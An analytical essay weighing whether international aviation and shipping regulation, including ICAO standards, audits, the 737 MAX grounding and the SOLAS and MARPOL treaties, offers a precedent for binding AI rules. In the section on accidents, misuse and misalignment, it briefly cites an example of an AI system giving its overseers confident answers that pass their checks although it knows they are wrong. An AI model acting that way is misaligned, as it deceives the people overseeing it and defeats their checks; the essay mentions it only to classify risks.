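# Aviation, shipping and telecommunications rules as a precedent for binding international AI rules

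## What is the argument from aviation, shipping and radio to AI?

Treaties set common technical and safety rules for civil aviation, merchant shipping and radio in nearly every state. Three United Nations agencies oversee these treaties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for international civil aviation and audits how well each state supervises its own airlines and airports. States agree rules on ship safety and pollution through the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) administers the treaty on radio frequencies and publishes technical recommendations for telecommunications.

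Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have treated these regimes as a precedent since at least 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) each described an international AI body modelled partly on them. Both papers rely on fears of weapons and malicious users, but a simpler version of the comparison doesn't need them. Aircraft crash, ships sink and radio stations interfere with each other without anyone intending it, and governments have still bound themselves to common rules. If AI systems can do comparable harm simply by failing at the jobs people give them, they may need similar rules.

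### The premises

In steps, the argument goes:

1. States have accepted binding international rules for aircraft, ships and radio.
2. Those rules arose to manage accidents and to secure interoperability, the ability of systems built by different makers or run under different authorities to work together. They did not arise to stop hostile uses.
3. AI systems that do what their makers intend can, once they are in wide use, fail together and cause harm across borders.
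4. AI therefore has a comparable case for binding international rules.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is a claim about history, and the third contains several claims about AI. One of them is that the failures are correlated, meaning that several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. This matters to a regulator because one error that appears in ten thousand offices in the same week is more like a cracked part in every aircraft of a given type, whereas unrelated errors in those offices are a problem only for the offices and perhaps for the local courts.

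The argument also needs further premises, because similar hazards can call for different remedies. The precedent applies to AI only if voluntary good practice falls short and someone can write requirements that an inspector can check. Even then, the argument shows only that AI has the same kind of case for binding international rules as aircraft, ships and radio. It does not predict that states would sign an agreement, and it leaves open what should be done about criminals.

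### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

The argument from aviation does not depend on how hard it will be to align very capable AI systems, that is, to make them pursue what their makers intend. Researchers disagree about that difficulty, and much of the debate over AI regulation depends on the answer. Airliners crash even though they have no aims of their own and their makers, owners and crew all want them to land safely. Similarly, an AI system could pursue exactly the goal its makers intended and still get the facts wrong or meet a situation that nobody had tested. Solving alignment would therefore not change the strength of premise 3.

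The argument from accidents is easy to confuse with another argument for regulation that also holds even if alignment succeeds. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a generally intelligent system aligned with human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk. Their argument assumes that someone uses the system maliciously, which the argument from accidents does not.

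Google DeepMind researchers drew the relevant lines in 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort harms by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent, and they give an example of each kind:

- **Misuse:** a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** a system gives its human overseers confident answers that stand up to their checks, although it has the information that the answers are wrong.
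- **Mistake:** an AI agent running a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut.

The argument includes only the power-grid case, which is an accident. The system in that case has a legitimate job, nobody is using it to attack anyone, and it has no aims that conflict with its operators' aims.

Other writers categorize AI risks differently, and "accident" can have a broader meaning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, applied it to any harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, including misaligned systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, groups unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions", but only unreliability counts as an accident here. Bias absorbed in training is a borderline case in the DeepMind scheme, because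 Shah and colleagues define what a system "knows" broadly enough that such a bias can count as misalignment. For the argument from aviation, it counts as an accident because it skews the system's judgement without giving the system an aim.

An accident can still be someone's fault, and safety rules are largely aimed at the choices that lead to such accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look bad next to its competitors. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, makes a similar point in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident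 vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, where he says that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and that people do blame Boeing for them.

The DeepMind paper also contains the most awkward objection to basing any argument on accidents. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on the mistakes of machines, so they leave mistakes out of the paper.

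But they count damage as "severe" only if it is consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. No air crash or shipwreck has come close to that, yet states wrote binding rules for aircraft and ships. The objection counts against treating AI mistakes as a threat to the species, but much less against treating them as governments treat aircraft defects. It still leaves doubt about whether a treaty is needed, because if ordinary engineering is enough, firms might do it without being required to.

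Correlated failure fits only partly under "mistakes". Shah and colleagues at DeepMind have a fourth category, structural risks, for harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. If hundreds of firms rely on the same model and it makes the same error for all of them, each error is a mistake, but no single firm could have prevented the combined damage by being more careful. They say that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions, and an international rule would be roughly that kind of response.

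### Binding rules, standards and recommendations

A binding rule is one that states must follow under a treaty. A standard is an agreed specification or level of performance, which manufacturers may ignore unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose voting members are national standards bodies, had published more than 24,500 standards when Trager and colleagues wrote. A recommendation is advice that a state or firm is free to decline. Usage varies between fields. ICAO publishes its rules as Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), and its Standards carry legal weight that ISO standards lack.

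AI already has many voluntary rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separates "hard law", meaning statutes and regulations, from "soft law", meaning standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. It cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and argues that firms can no longer tell which ones to follow. Governments have also issued declarations, at Bletchley in 2023 and at Seoul and Shanghai in 2024, but as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, these are not binding international safety rules. The Council of Europe does have a legally binding convention on AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the reliability of systems such as grid controllers.

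Treaty rules bind states, which then write them into the national law that airlines, shipowners and broadcasters obey. ICAO explains in its profile on Impactpool, a recruitment site, that it is not a global regulator and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other states. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. This is a market-access condition, a rule that lets in foreign aircraft, ships or products only if they, or the state that oversees them, meet a standard.

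Market pressure of this sort can work without a treaty. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their interest. So an argument that international AI rules should have real consequences does not by itself show that they should be binding.

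### Who has drawn the comparison, and why

Ho and colleagues asked which AI governance jobs need to be done internationally and grouped them into four hypothetical institutions. One of these, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", would set standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. They cite ICAO, the ITU and the FATF as examples of bodies that spread standards, and ICAO, the IMO and the FATF as examples of bodies that check on states. Trager and colleagues developed the idea of checking on states into a detailed plan for an International AI Organization. It would use jurisdictional certification, which means checking and certifying a state's system of regulation instead of individual firms or products. The two papers share three authors (Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie), so they are better read as one line of thought than as two groups reaching the same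 view independently.

Neither paper argues from accidents alone. Ho and colleagues nearly always mention accidents and misuse together, and their examples of global danger include chemical weapons and malware. Trager and colleagues add stolen models, biological weapons, human extinction, and a race to the bottom in which states relax their rules to favour their own firms. The case based only on accidents is thinner. Ho and colleagues observe that it is hard to build systems that behave as intended in novel circumstances, and that people will have growing reasons to use them where an accident could have serious global consequences. Trager and colleagues observe that an accident in an online service can immediately harm people around the world, and that one major failure could turn the public against AI everywhere, much as Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power.

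The accident-only version differs from the 2023 proposals in two other ways. First, Trager and colleagues concentrate on "frontier" models, those capable enough to endanger public safety, and Ho and colleagues would likewise focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. But if the worry is correlated failure, a mediocre model used in half the world's payroll software matters more than a highly capable one with few users. Second, Trager and colleagues note in a footnote that certification needs no special treaty powers, because access to markets supplies the incentive. Someone who defends binding rules on the basis of accidents alone therefore has to make a stronger claim than they do about the form of the rules, and has less danger to cite in support of it.

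A closer match is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Dated November 2025 and posted on the preprint server arXiv a year later, it credits ICAO and the IMO with making international transport safer and more interoperable through common standards, incident investigation and audits. It suggests that AI governance borrow from them on infrastructure safety, interoperability between platforms and the tracing of accidents. The comparison takes up one paragraph and one row of a table, alongside lessons from nuclear safety, climate, trade and public health, and the paper warns that AI is too autonomous and changeable to govern by simply copying an existing institution. A follow-up from the same programme, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), asks for coordinated evaluation,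 verification and incident reporting. Its definition of an AI incident includes attacks, because it covers harm from the use of a system as well as from its failure.

Others want to adopt only part of the aviation model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds it most useful for incident reporting, and takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reports from liability and have an independent authority investigate incidents. On this account, aviation accepts that some failures will happen and puts great effort into learning from each.

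Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies that includes one on ICAO, concludes that it is more useful to ask which functions to borrow than which institution to imitate. Microsoft also points out that ICAO dates from the end of the Second World War, when formal treaties were more likely to gain traction than they are now. That seems right, and it limits what the precedent can show about governments' willingness to agree to treaties today. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists ICAO among many models that scholars have applied to AI, from the physics laboratory CERN to arms control treaties. Writers will choose a precedent that fits how they already think of AI, such as arms control if they see it as a weapon or ICAO if they see it as machinery. Their choice is not evidence that the precedent fits, so the similarity has to be checked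 separately.

### What the argument has to show

The history needs checking first, because if fear of attack was a major reason states created these regimes, they are poor evidence for what states will do about accidents alone. Two sources give some reason to suspect that it was. The encyclopedia article *International Civil Aviation Organization* includes the prevention of "unlawful interference" among the subjects of ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues quote the IMO on the "serious and far reaching" consequences for a state that falls out of compliance, and the quotation comes from an IMO page about maritime security. If the suspicion proved correct, the argument would lose its precedent, though AI rules might have other grounds.

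Another question is whether AI failures are correlated. This has to be measured, because wide use of AI doesn't establish it: many systems could each be wrong about different things.

Correlated failures would also have to cross borders in a way that national law cannot handle. If an error strikes twenty countries at once but each could have protected itself with a domestic rule, it is not yet an international problem.

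The argument also requires that voluntary standards be inadequate. Companies often adopt a common technical standard without a treaty because they benefit from being compatible. The case for a binding obligation depends on some firms or states gaining by staying out while others bear the cost of complying.

Last, someone has to be able to write the rule. An aircraft has a known purpose and a list of conditions it must survive. A general-purpose AI model has neither, and its makers might well replace it before negotiators agree on a test for it. In 2023, Ho and colleagues worried that international standard-setting would be too slow for AI. A reliability rule would also need a definition of failure precise enough that inspectors in different countries would reach the same result on the same system.

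## How did aviation get binding rules, and how do they bind?

Aviation came under national law almost as soon as people could fly. In April 1784, five months after the Montgolfier brothers' balloon made its first circuit, the Paris police banned unlicensed balloon flights. Governments later began inspecting aircraft and examining pilots under different rules, which became a nuisance once aircraft crossed borders. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang, 2009) traces the attempts to replace these national rules with common ones.

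### From Paris to Chicago

In 1910 delegates from nineteen states spent six weeks in Paris drafting a treaty. They agreed on 41 articles, covering matters such as registration, airworthiness and pilots' licences, and on annexes about aircraft markings and air traffic. The technical rules were nearly ready, but the conference failed because the delegates could not settle whether a state had to let foreign aircraft fly over its territory as freely as its own.

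The Paris Convention of 1919 settled the dispute over who controls airspace by giving every state complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. Its members also agreed to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and to follow common rules on aircraft registration, lights, signals and avoiding collisions. A new International Commission for Air Navigation could amend the convention's technical annexes, and its amendments bound every member.

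The Paris Convention was stricter on paper than today's system, but only 32 states joined it. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed out, and two other groups of states made rival conventions in Madrid in 1926 and Havana in 1928. Huang counts the inflexible annexes among the Paris Convention's weaknesses. The United States was also reluctant to join partly because of the convention's ties to the League of Nations.

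Delegates from 54 states met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan for aviation after the war. Safety rules were uncontroversial, but the delegates disagreed about commercial rights. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely on international routes, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out the traffic, and the conference never settled the dispute. Under Article 6 of the resulting *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, a scheduled international service needs permission from each state it flies over or into. Governments have traded these permissions in bilateral agreements ever since. The convention kept the 1919 rule on sovereignty, applied only to civil aircraft, and created ICAO, whose work has been mostly technical.

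ICAO's Council issued its first standards in 1948, on the licensing of pilots and crew, according to UN Today. The organisation now has 193 member states. The comparison with the 1919 treaty suggests that states will join a system of technical rules more readily if they can depart from a rule they cannot accept. But the comparison covers only two treaties, and the end of a world war may also have helped the second gain members.

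### How a standard becomes binding

Most standards begin with a panel of specialists, normally no more than fifteen, who give their own professional opinions and do not speak for the governments that nominated them. Their draft goes to ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts, which usually sends it to every member state for comment. Huang points out that the panel system favours rich countries, which have more experts and can give them more support, and that the higher bodies find it hard to separate the parts of a package once a panel has put it together.

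The draft then goes to the Council. Article 37 lists the subjects on which ICAO may set standards, from airworthiness to accident investigation, and adds any other matter concerned with the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. Under Article 54 the Council adopts the standards and publishes them as annexes to the convention. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote under Article 90. The Council has 36 members, so 24 states can adopt a standard for all 193 member states.

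After the vote, the Council submits the standard to every member state. The standard takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of member states (currently 97) register their disapproval. States that don't object are therefore counted as consenting, and parliaments don't have to ratify each new standard as they would a new treaty.

Article 38 also allows a state that cannot or will not comply with an international standard to depart from it, but the state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. If a standard is amended, a state that does not intend to change its own rules has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other members. Nobody has to approve the difference, and nothing in the article limits how many a state may file.

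A state that opts out can keep a lower standard at home, but other states don't have to accept the aircraft and crews it certifies under that standard. Article 33 obliges states to recognise a foreign aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and its crew's licences, only if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, the certificate must list every shortcoming. Article 40 then bars the aircraft from international flights unless each state it enters gives permission.

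No state has national airspace over the high seas, so no state can choose the rules that apply there. Article 12 provides that the rules of the air in force over the high seas "shall be those established under this Convention". A state may adapt traffic rules for its own territory, but an aircraft halfway across the Atlantic follows ICAO's. This is the closest ICAO comes to making law directly.

Amending an annex is slow by the standards of software. Huang quotes a 1981 Air Navigation Commission estimate that it normally takes 18 to 24 months. Article 41 adds to the delay, because a new airworthiness standard does not apply to any aircraft type whose prototype is submitted for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. Few AI models stay in use long enough for a rule made on that timetable to apply to them.

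ICAO found a quicker way to update its rules on dangerous goods. The detailed instructions for packing and carrying them change by about a tenth every year, so in 1981 the Council put them in a separate document that it can revise by a simple majority. A standard in Annex 18 requires states to follow the current edition. The French representative did not want this to become a precedent, and the United States filed a difference because its domestic law requires it to make such regulations itself. The arrangement has lasted despite these objections, and it partly answers the worry of Ho and colleagues that international standard-setting would be too slow for AI.

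### How binding is a rule with an opt-out?

Lawyers have disagreed since the start about whether the annexes bind states. Edward Warner, presenting a committee's report at the Chicago conference, said that the annexes had "no compulsory force". The jurist Thomas Buergenthal later argued that states need to comply only where practicable, and that each state in effect judges this for itself. But Assad Kotaite, a former president of the ICAO Council, called the system watertight, because a state must either comply or notify ICAO of how its rules differ.

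Huang, who worked at ICAO, is closer to Kotaite and treats compliance as the general rule and the opt-out as an exception. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* expresses the same idea by calling ICAO standards "presumptively binding", which seems the best reading of the text. A state must comply unless it openly objects, and if it objects, it must disclose what it does instead. Over the high seas, it must comply even if it objects. This obligation is weaker than an ordinary treaty promise but stronger than ICAO's Recommended Practices, which a state can ignore without telling anyone.

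For about fifty years, many states neglected even their duty to tell ICAO whether they complied with its standards. Relatively few did so, and some developing countries lacked the expertise to work it out. Michael Milde, a former director of ICAO's Legal Bureau, compared the standards to the emperor's new clothes, which everybody praised while the emperor was naked. Nearly every state had joined the treaty, but it had produced very little reliable information about what they were doing.

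The convention's own penalties are serious for a state or airline that has already lost a formal dispute, but they are poorly suited to a regulator that has too few inspectors. The Council must report infractions to the member states, and it can decide disputes between them, subject to appeal. If an airline defies a final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline. A state in default loses its vote in ICAO.

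### Audits and restrictions on foreign airlines

ICAO began auditing its members in 1999, after the heads of national aviation authorities called for mandatory audits at a conference two years earlier. The programme is a working example of the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues propose for AI. The auditors look at eight elements:

- aviation legislation
- operating regulations
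- the structure of the authority
- the training of its staff
- the technical guidance it provides
- licensing and approvals
- surveillance
- the resolution of safety problems

Each state first signs a memorandum agreeing to the audit. The audit team examines documents and visits the country. The state then responds with a plan to fix the problems the team found, and ICAO issues a final report.

The worldwide average score is still mediocre. ICAO reported in July 2026 that it had reached 69 per cent, or 69.8 according to Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025*. States were weakest at resolving known safety problems, employing enough qualified technical staff, and carrying out continuing inspections. These are the expensive parts of regulation, and a state can have excellent aviation laws without them.

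The US restrictions on foreign airlines apply to whole countries. Under an assessment programme begun in 1992, the FAA places countries in Category 1 if their oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it falls short on any of the eight elements. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but cannot expand them or start new ones. New code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number, is also forbidden. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed only Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the six members of the Eastern Caribbean's joint aviation authority in Category 2 as of 18 April 2025.

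The delegates at Chicago could not agree on open skies, so each state kept the power to refuse foreign airlines. Much of the enforcement of the safety rules they did agree on now depends on that power. The FAA cites Article 6 of the Chicago Convention as part of its legal basis for this enforcement. To refuse entry to AI services that cross borders online, governments would have to create a comparable power or extend their existing trade and product laws.

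Since 2006 the European Union (EU) has published a list of airlines that it bans from European airspace or allows in only under restrictions. The European Commission can ban every airline that a state oversees if it decides that the state's regulator is at fault. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began removing the safest from the list in 2009, and cleared the last in 2018.

### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

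In January 2015, for example, ICAO's auditors found 33 significant safety concerns in Thailand, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025), which takes its figures from the Thai regulator. Thailand scored 33.53 per cent. ICAO warned the government in March and, when it had not made the improvements within ninety days, published a red flag against the country in June. Such a flag means that the state is not supervising its airlines and aircraft well enough. It does not necessarily mean that any of them is unsafe, as JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) explained.

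The FAA reassessed Thailand in July 2015, held talks with the government until late October, and downgraded it to Category 2 in December. Reuters, in VnExpress' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, attributed the decision to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. The FAA had first downgraded Thailand in 1996, but only until the following year, according to its announcement republished in AviationPros' *FAA Announces Revised Safety Rating for the Kingdom of Thailand* (2015). The European Commission reached a different decision within days of the FAA's in December 2015, leaving Thailand's airlines off the EU list.

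Thailand took almost a decade to recover. ICAO removed the red flag in 2017, when Thailand's score was still 41.11 per cent, because the flag applied to the most serious failings, not the total score. The score reached 65.83 per cent in 2019. It fell to 61.60 per cent in 2022 only because ICAO had changed its audit questions, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

The FAA began a new assessment of Thailand in November 2024 and made 36 findings. Thailand resolved them by March 2025 and regained Category 1 in April, according to the Thai regulator CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). An ICAO audit that autumn gave the country a preliminary score of 87.71 per cent, compared with a world average of 70.50 per cent.

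It is unclear how much of this the American restriction achieved. Thai Airways had already ended its loss-making US flights in 2015, shortly before the downgrade, and ch-aviation reported that it had no immediate plans to resume them when the restriction ended, so the direct commercial loss must have been small. But the Thai government's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* links the upgrade to new routes to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong as well, so a US rating may matter in markets the FAA does not control. A market-access condition works best on companies that want to enter the market, and only a few governments have a market large enough for such a condition to matter.

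### Investigating accidents

Article 26 requires a state to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and someone dies or suffers serious injury, or when the accident points to a serious technical defect. The state where the aircraft is registered may send observers and must receive the findings. Annex 13 sets out the detailed procedure and also gives the states of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer a right to take part, so that the people who know the aircraft best are present but the investigating state does not depend on them entirely.

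Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators should send a preliminary report within thirty days and publish a final one within twelve months if possible. They often miss the twelve-month deadline. India's investigation of the June 2025 Air India crash at Ahmedabad was still running in July 2026, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

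This is useful to regulators mainly because a finding about one aircraft can apply to thousands. If a design defect causes a crash, every aircraft with the same design may be at risk, whereas the lessons from a crash caused by a tired pilot may apply to only one airline. Software has made design defects more uniform because every copy contains the same faulty code, while a fault in a physical part such as a bolt may affect only one batch.

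### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose rose too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

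The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Other regulators had relied heavily on that certificate. An importing country's authority usually validates the original approval of a new design under a bilateral agreement and makes only limited checks. This avoids much duplicated work, but it also meant that when the FAA failed to see how dangerous MCAS was, regulators around the world approved the aircraft with the defect in place.

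After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

States grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash, and importing countries acted before the United States, which exports it. China grounded its fleet on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU closed their airspace to the aircraft on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March, by which time the grounding covered all 387 aircraft in service. ICAO never ordered a grounding. Each state acted under its own law, and Article 9 of the convention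 allows a state to restrict flights over its territory immediately for public safety, provided that it treats aircraft from all foreign states alike.

The aircraft also returned to service at different times in different places. The FAA cleared the redesigned 737 MAX in November 2020. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did its own review and cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on it again until January 2023. Ethiopia's final report on its crash came out in December 2022, nearly three years past the twelve-month target, and American and French investigators objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

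The case is a warning for anyone proposing AI rules on this model. Mutual recognition makes a common standard worth having, because a product approved once can be sold everywhere. But it also means that when the first regulator makes a mistake, the others tend to repeat it. Independent authorities were able to limit the damage in March 2019 because they had kept the legal power to disagree with the FAA and enough confidence in their own judgement to use it.

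### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched its nose down without a command from the pilots. The movement was limited, the autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft lost little height. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer, the elevator aileron computer, as a possible contributing factor. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), in the worst case the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, could move violently enough to load the aircraft's structure beyond what it can bear.

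Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the A320's flight controls depend on (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). EASA traced the weakness to a software update. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly fifteen times as many as the 737 MAX grounding did.

This time the order started with the designer and spread within a day. Airbus told airlines on 28 November to replace the computer or its software. EASA, which oversees Airbus's designs, issued an emergency directive the same day that barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers after 29 November until they were fixed. Airlines could still fly an unfixed aircraft empty to a repair base, in up to three flights. EASA's directive prompted an American emergency order, also dated 28 November, to every known US owner and operator of the aircraft concerned (FAA, 2026).

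ICAO's Annex 8, on airworthiness, obliges the state responsible for a design to send safety information of this kind to the states where the aircraft are registered, and those states decide what to require. The directives themselves were European and American law.

Most of the fleet needed only an easy repair, which ch-aviation (2025) described as essentially a reversal of the recent update. The repair took a few hours at most and could happen between flights, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Aircraft without the faulty version kept flying. EASA issued a revised directive in July 2026 that clarified which computers were affected and allowed airlines to install other safe versions.

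Regulators acted on the A320 before anyone died, a large improvement on the 737 MAX. But the A320 case was easier. Airbus itself was asking for the order, a safe earlier version already existed, and airlines knew which computer was in which aircraft. To recall a faulty AI model, a regulator would likewise need to know who was running which version, and those users would need something safe to go back to.

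### How much safer has flying become, and did ICAO cause it?

Flying has become much safer. The MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. According to ICAO figures cited by Huang, there were about 0.025 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres in 2000 and 0.02 in 2006.

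Recent years look much less tidy. ICAO (2025) and its July 2026 release give these figures for scheduled commercial flights:

| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, yet deaths rose because the Air India crash alone killed 260 people. With so few fatal accidents, a single year's death toll is a poor measure of whether flying is getting safer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, put the 2025 accident rate at 1.32 per million flights, down from 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. Accident counts also depend on how an accident is defined. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, while ICAO counted 85, four of them fatal. Differing definitions could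 also distort comparisons of AI incident rates between countries.

ICAO caused at most part of the long decline in risk. By Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk had already fallen by almost three-quarters before the audits began in 1999. It fell faster afterwards, so the audits may have helped, but airlines were also buying better aircraft and equipment at the time.

Much of the technical substance also came from elsewhere. Huang describes Annex 8 as broad objectives that national codes have to fill in. For example, it requires anti-collision lights to suit the conditions in which they will operate, but leaves the detailed specification to a manual with no legal force. ICAO has also often been late to require new safety equipment. The US Congress passed a law in 1987 requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of a coming collision and tells them to climb or descend, and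 American airlines had fitted it by the end of 1993. ICAO's worldwide requirement for large airliners took effect in 2003, extending the rule to countries that might not have adopted it by themselves.

Airlines also account for part of the difference. In 2025, carriers on IATA's voluntary audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and the rest had 2.55, according to the travel blog intravelreport (2026), which repeats IATA's report. The registry cannot explain the whole gap, because well-run airlines are more likely to join, but airlines under the same treaty still have very different safety records.

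It may be impossible to test ICAO's effect cleanly, because almost every state belongs to it, leaving no comparable group of non-members. Comparing states with high and low audit scores wouldn't settle the question either, because countries that can afford good inspectors can usually also afford newer aircraft and better airports. The FAA reports "tangible improvements" in foreign oversight since its own programme began, but it is judging its own work, and its claim is about the quality of regulators, not the number of crashes.

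The case for ICAO's contribution is strongest where countries could not have acted alone. No single country could have written the rules for aircraft over the high seas, or given every other country a reason to trust its certificates. The case is weaker for the safety of the aircraft themselves, because a handful of national regulators and manufacturers were responsible for most of it and would probably have achieved much of it without a treaty.

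## How did shipping get binding rules, and how do they bind?

Shipping got its rules one treaty at a time, whereas aviation got most of its rules from one conference, held when the industry was still young. According to IMO's *Conventions*, states made early treaties on tonnage measurement, collisions and signalling, and by the end of the nineteenth century people had suggested a permanent maritime body to oversee such matters. The IMO came into existence only in 1958 and is now responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements.

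Shipwrecks helped bring about the major shipping treaties, and histories of shipping law usually link each treaty to one. But some wrecks led to treaties much more directly than others, and several of the treaties took many years to become binding.

### The Titanic and the first safety convention

The Titanic sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. It carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board, which was legal because British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage and the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. The Titanic measured more than 46,000. Britain invited other maritime states to a conference in London, and in January 1914 they signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It required a lifeboat place for everyone on board and set up a patrol to watch for ice in the North Atlantic.

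These requirements match the failures of that night so closely that it is hard to doubt the sinking led to them. But the convention did not take effect in July 1915 as planned, because the First World War had begun. Some states copied parts of it into their own law, and the ice patrol went ahead anyway. States signed a second SOLAS convention in 1929, which came into force in 1933, more than twenty years after the sinking. They adopted replacements in 1948, 1960 and 1974.

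### The Torrey Canyon and MARPOL

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off the south-west coast of England and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. In 1973 states adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which many accounts attribute to the wreck.

The link between the Torrey Canyon spill and MARPOL is looser than the one between the Titanic and SOLAS. States had had a treaty on oil pollution since 1954, but in 1967 they had no international rule on who pays for the damage from a spill, or on what a coastal state may do about a foreign wreck outside its waters. They agreed conventions on both in 1969, which were a more direct response to the spill than MARPOL was.

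The oil rules in MARPOL dealt largely with oil that tankers released on purpose, a practice the political scientist Ronald Mitchell describes in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). After delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or roughly 400 tons on an average voyage, still clung to the tank walls. The captain pumped the oily water into the sea before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to dispose of it. Tankers released a million tonnes or more of oil a year in this way, twice as much as accidents spilled.

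MARPOL nearly failed. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and together they had less than one per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. One obstacle was the cost of complying with its annex on chemicals. After a run of tanker accidents in and near American waters in the winter of 1976–77, states met again in February 1978 and agreed that governments could accept the oil rules first and the chemical rules later. The oil rules took effect on 2 October 1983, more than sixteen years after the Torrey Canyon ran aground.

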